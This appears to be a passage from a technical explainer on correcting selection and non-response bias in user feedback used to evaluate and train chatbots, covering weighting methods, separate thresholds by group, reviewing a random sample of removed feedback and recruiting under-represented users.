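Here f is the share of the group that survives the filter, and ρ is the correlation between surviving and giving a particular answer. Suppose f is 8% and ρ is only 0.05. If half the group prefers the longer answer, about 58% of the survivors do. The survivors estimate the group's preference about as accurately as 35 randomly chosen people would, whether the group has ten thousand members or a million.

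Surveys of COVID-19 vaccination in India had this problem in 2021. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compared two of them with official records. A self-selected survey with about 25,000 respondents overestimated the share of vaccinated adults by an average of 37%, even after weighting. A designed survey of about 2,700 people was off by 14%.

Only information about the removed people can reveal such a difference. This is another reason to keep a small random sample of what a filter removes.

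### Two methods for missing responses

Most users give no feedback, so a filter has nothing from them to remove. Two 2026 papers try to correct for this absent feedback, which both treat as missing not at random.

Morandi and Viswanathan want to estimate how often a system's answers satisfy its users. They start with post-stratification, which sorts conversations by topic, estimates satisfaction within each topic, and averages the results, weighted by each topic's share of all conversations. This corrects for some topics attracting more ratings than others, but not for dissatisfied users rating more often than satisfied ones within a topic.

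Statistics alone can't solve that second problem. Suppose that 2,000 conversations produce 70 thumbs-up and 175 thumbs-down. Those counts would result if half of the users were satisfied, and 7% of the satisfied users and 17.5% of the others left a rating. They would also result if 80% were satisfied and the rates were about 4.4% and 44%. The developer therefore has to assume something about how people respond.

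Morandi and Viswanathan tested several assumptions on 20,000 answers that GPT-4 had already scored. They counted high scores as satisfaction, then simulated users who were up to ten times as likely to respond when dissatisfied.

| Method | Assumption about who responds | Estimated satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Raw ratings | Satisfied and dissatisfied users respond equally often | 26% |
| Inverse weighting by topic | They respond equally often within each topic | 38% |
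| Model with shared response rates | The difference between them is the same in every topic | 85% |
| Model with typical rates supplied | About 7% of satisfied users respond, and dissatisfied ones are about 2.5 times as likely to | 55% |
| Correct answer | | 62% |

The last model came closest, and its 95% interval contained the correct answer in all 50 repetitions of the simulation. But the interval was typically about 40 percentage points wide. The supplied rates also suited the simulation well, since 7% is the midpoint of the simulated baseline response rates, which ranged from 2% to 12%. When dissatisfied users were no more likely to respond than satisfied ones, the model was off by 12.5 points and the raw ratings were off by 2.5.

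The method also first applies its own filter. It discarded 49% of the conversations because they didn't fit into a large enough topic, so people who ask about unusual things don't affect the estimate.

The 2026 paper's example from a real system, in which ratings implied 34% quality against an estimated 83%, comes from *Bias-Corrected Multi-Agent User Feedback Analysis System for LLM Performance Optimization* (Gupta and Morandi, 2025). This is a defensive publication, which describes an invention so that nobody else can patent it. Its abstract gives neither figure. The 2026 paper isn't independent confirmation, because Morandi co-wrote both works. In the 2026 paper's tests, the core method from the 2025 publication missed the correct answer by 26 points.

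The accuracy of the 83% estimate is therefore unknown, and the estimate depends heavily on how much more likely dissatisfied users are to respond than satisfied ones. If they are 2.5 times as likely, which Morandi and Viswanathan use as a typical value, the same ratings would imply only 56%, ignoring differences between topics.

Wang and colleagues train a reward model on actions such as copying an answer. They assume that a user copies an answer only if the user both likes it and is inclined to act, for instance because it's something to paste into a document. If p is the probability that the user likes an answer and t the probability that the user acts, then

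P(liked, given no copy) = p × (1 − t) / (1 − p × t)

Suppose a user has a 60% chance of liking an answer (p = 0.6), a 50% chance of copying it if they like it (t = 0.5), and never copies an answer they dislike. If they don't copy the answer, there is still a 43% chance they liked it. In casual conversation, where people rarely copy anything, t might be 0.05, which would raise that chance to 59%. The method estimates p and t together for each answer and trains the reward model on the resulting probabilities instead of counting every uncopied answer as disliked.

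The team simulated copying on three public datasets with known ratings. They measured accuracy by R², the share of the variation in those ratings that a model explains. Treating uncopied answers as disliked gave an R² of 0.12, 0.15 and 0.55 on the three datasets, and the team's method raised these to 0.31, 0.52 and 0.79. It also beat the 14 other alternatives on each dataset.

The mathematical guarantee is weaker than these results. Wang and colleagues assume that, for a given prompt and answer, whether a user acts doesn't depend on whether the user likes the answer. They prove the method unbiased only if its estimated probabilities are correct. Data on copying alone can't ensure correct estimates, because they give only the product of the probabilities of liking and acting. An answer that 60% of users like and 10% act on gets as many copies as one with the figures reversed.

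Both methods correct for who responds but don't account for who is filtered out. Neither has a variable for the user's group, so applied after an English-only filter, they would estimate the satisfaction only of people who write in English. Filter bias is in one way easier to correct than response bias, because the developer wrote the rule and can count whom it removes, while nobody can directly count the satisfied users who stayed silent.

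### Down-weighting instead of dropping

A developer who can still change the filter has better options than repairing its output. The mildest is to give suspect feedback a low weight instead of zero. This does little harm if the suspect votes are merely careless, because random votes mostly cancel out in a ranking. They do make the differences between answers look smaller. The weight could also depend on how confident voters say they are, a question the researchers in the MIT report suggest asking.

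Giving flagged votes a low weight instead of discarding them leaves more room for manipulation. Suppose that 1,000 sincere voters prefer answer A by 60% to 40%, and an attacker's script adds 500 votes for B, all of which the filter flags. At a weight of 0.1, A's share falls only to 57%. But if the script adds 5,000 votes, A's share falls to 40% and B wins. The attacker needs ten times as many votes as at full weight, which may not be enough protection when votes cost almost nothing.

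Capping the combined weight of all flagged votes at 5% of the total would keep A at 57% no matter how many votes the script adds. The sincere people among the flagged voters would share that 5% with the bots, so a large attack would leave them with almost no weight.

### Separate thresholds for groups

If a filter gives one group lower scores for no good reason, the developer can lower that group's threshold. In the earlier example with two bell curves, a cutoff at group A's median passed 50% of group A and 38% of group B. Lowering group B's cutoff by 0.3 standard deviations raises its pass rate to 50%. Similar logic underlies NUTMEG, which compares annotators with their own group, and reward models that account for a user's persona.

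If one group submits more spam than others, equal pass rates would let the extra spam through. The developer should instead aim to wrongly exclude the same share of each group's genuine feedback.

The developer must also know which group each user belongs to. Relying on what users say about themselves invites abuse, since a manipulator can claim to belong to the group with the lowest threshold. Thresholds based on language avoid much of this problem, because the developer can identify the language from the text. Penedo and colleagues' results for web text, where Swahili needed a far lower threshold than Arabic, are a good argument for setting thresholds by language.

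### Human review

Human reviewers can catch mistakes that no threshold would, but they are slow. If a filter removes 500,000 conversations and each takes two minutes to read, one person working full time would need more than eight years to review them all.

Reviewers should spend some of their time on a random sample of everything the filter rejects. Reviewing only the borderline cases saves time and works for filters whose scores reflect real uncertainty, but it misses mistakes the filter makes with high confidence, such as the African American English tweet that a classifier labeled as Danish.

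Such a sample can also help repair the training data. In the audit example, the filters removed 1,571 people. If reviewers read the feedback of a random 10% of them, they would find about 13 people with usable feedback from group A and 55 from group B. The developer could restore these 68 people with a weight of ten each, to represent everyone whose usable feedback was removed. Unlike ordinary reweighting, this works even if the removed people differ from those who passed, or if a whole group failed the filter, provided the sample includes some of that group's members. Weights of ten still give a few people a lot of influence, which only a larger sample would reduce.

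### Recruiting the missing people

When a group barely uses the product or its feedback no longer exists, the developer has to collect new feedback from that group. Adding 271 people from group B would bring it up to 350, the number of people left in group A after filtering. The total would rise from 429 people to 700, and the effective sample size would rise from 258 to 700 because the weights would no longer be needed. New feedback from a scarce group therefore helps much more than the same amount from a common one.

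Recruiting costs money, and in many languages the developer would also need to find people who can check the work. A paid annotator in Lagos may also want different things from a chatbot than someone there who uses it to write a job application, even if both are classified in the same group. The developer can reduce this difference by recruiting from among the product's own users and asking them to rate answers to questions they have asked. Recruiting only current users leaves out people who gave up on the product because it served them badly, so some of the recruits should be people who have stopped using it.
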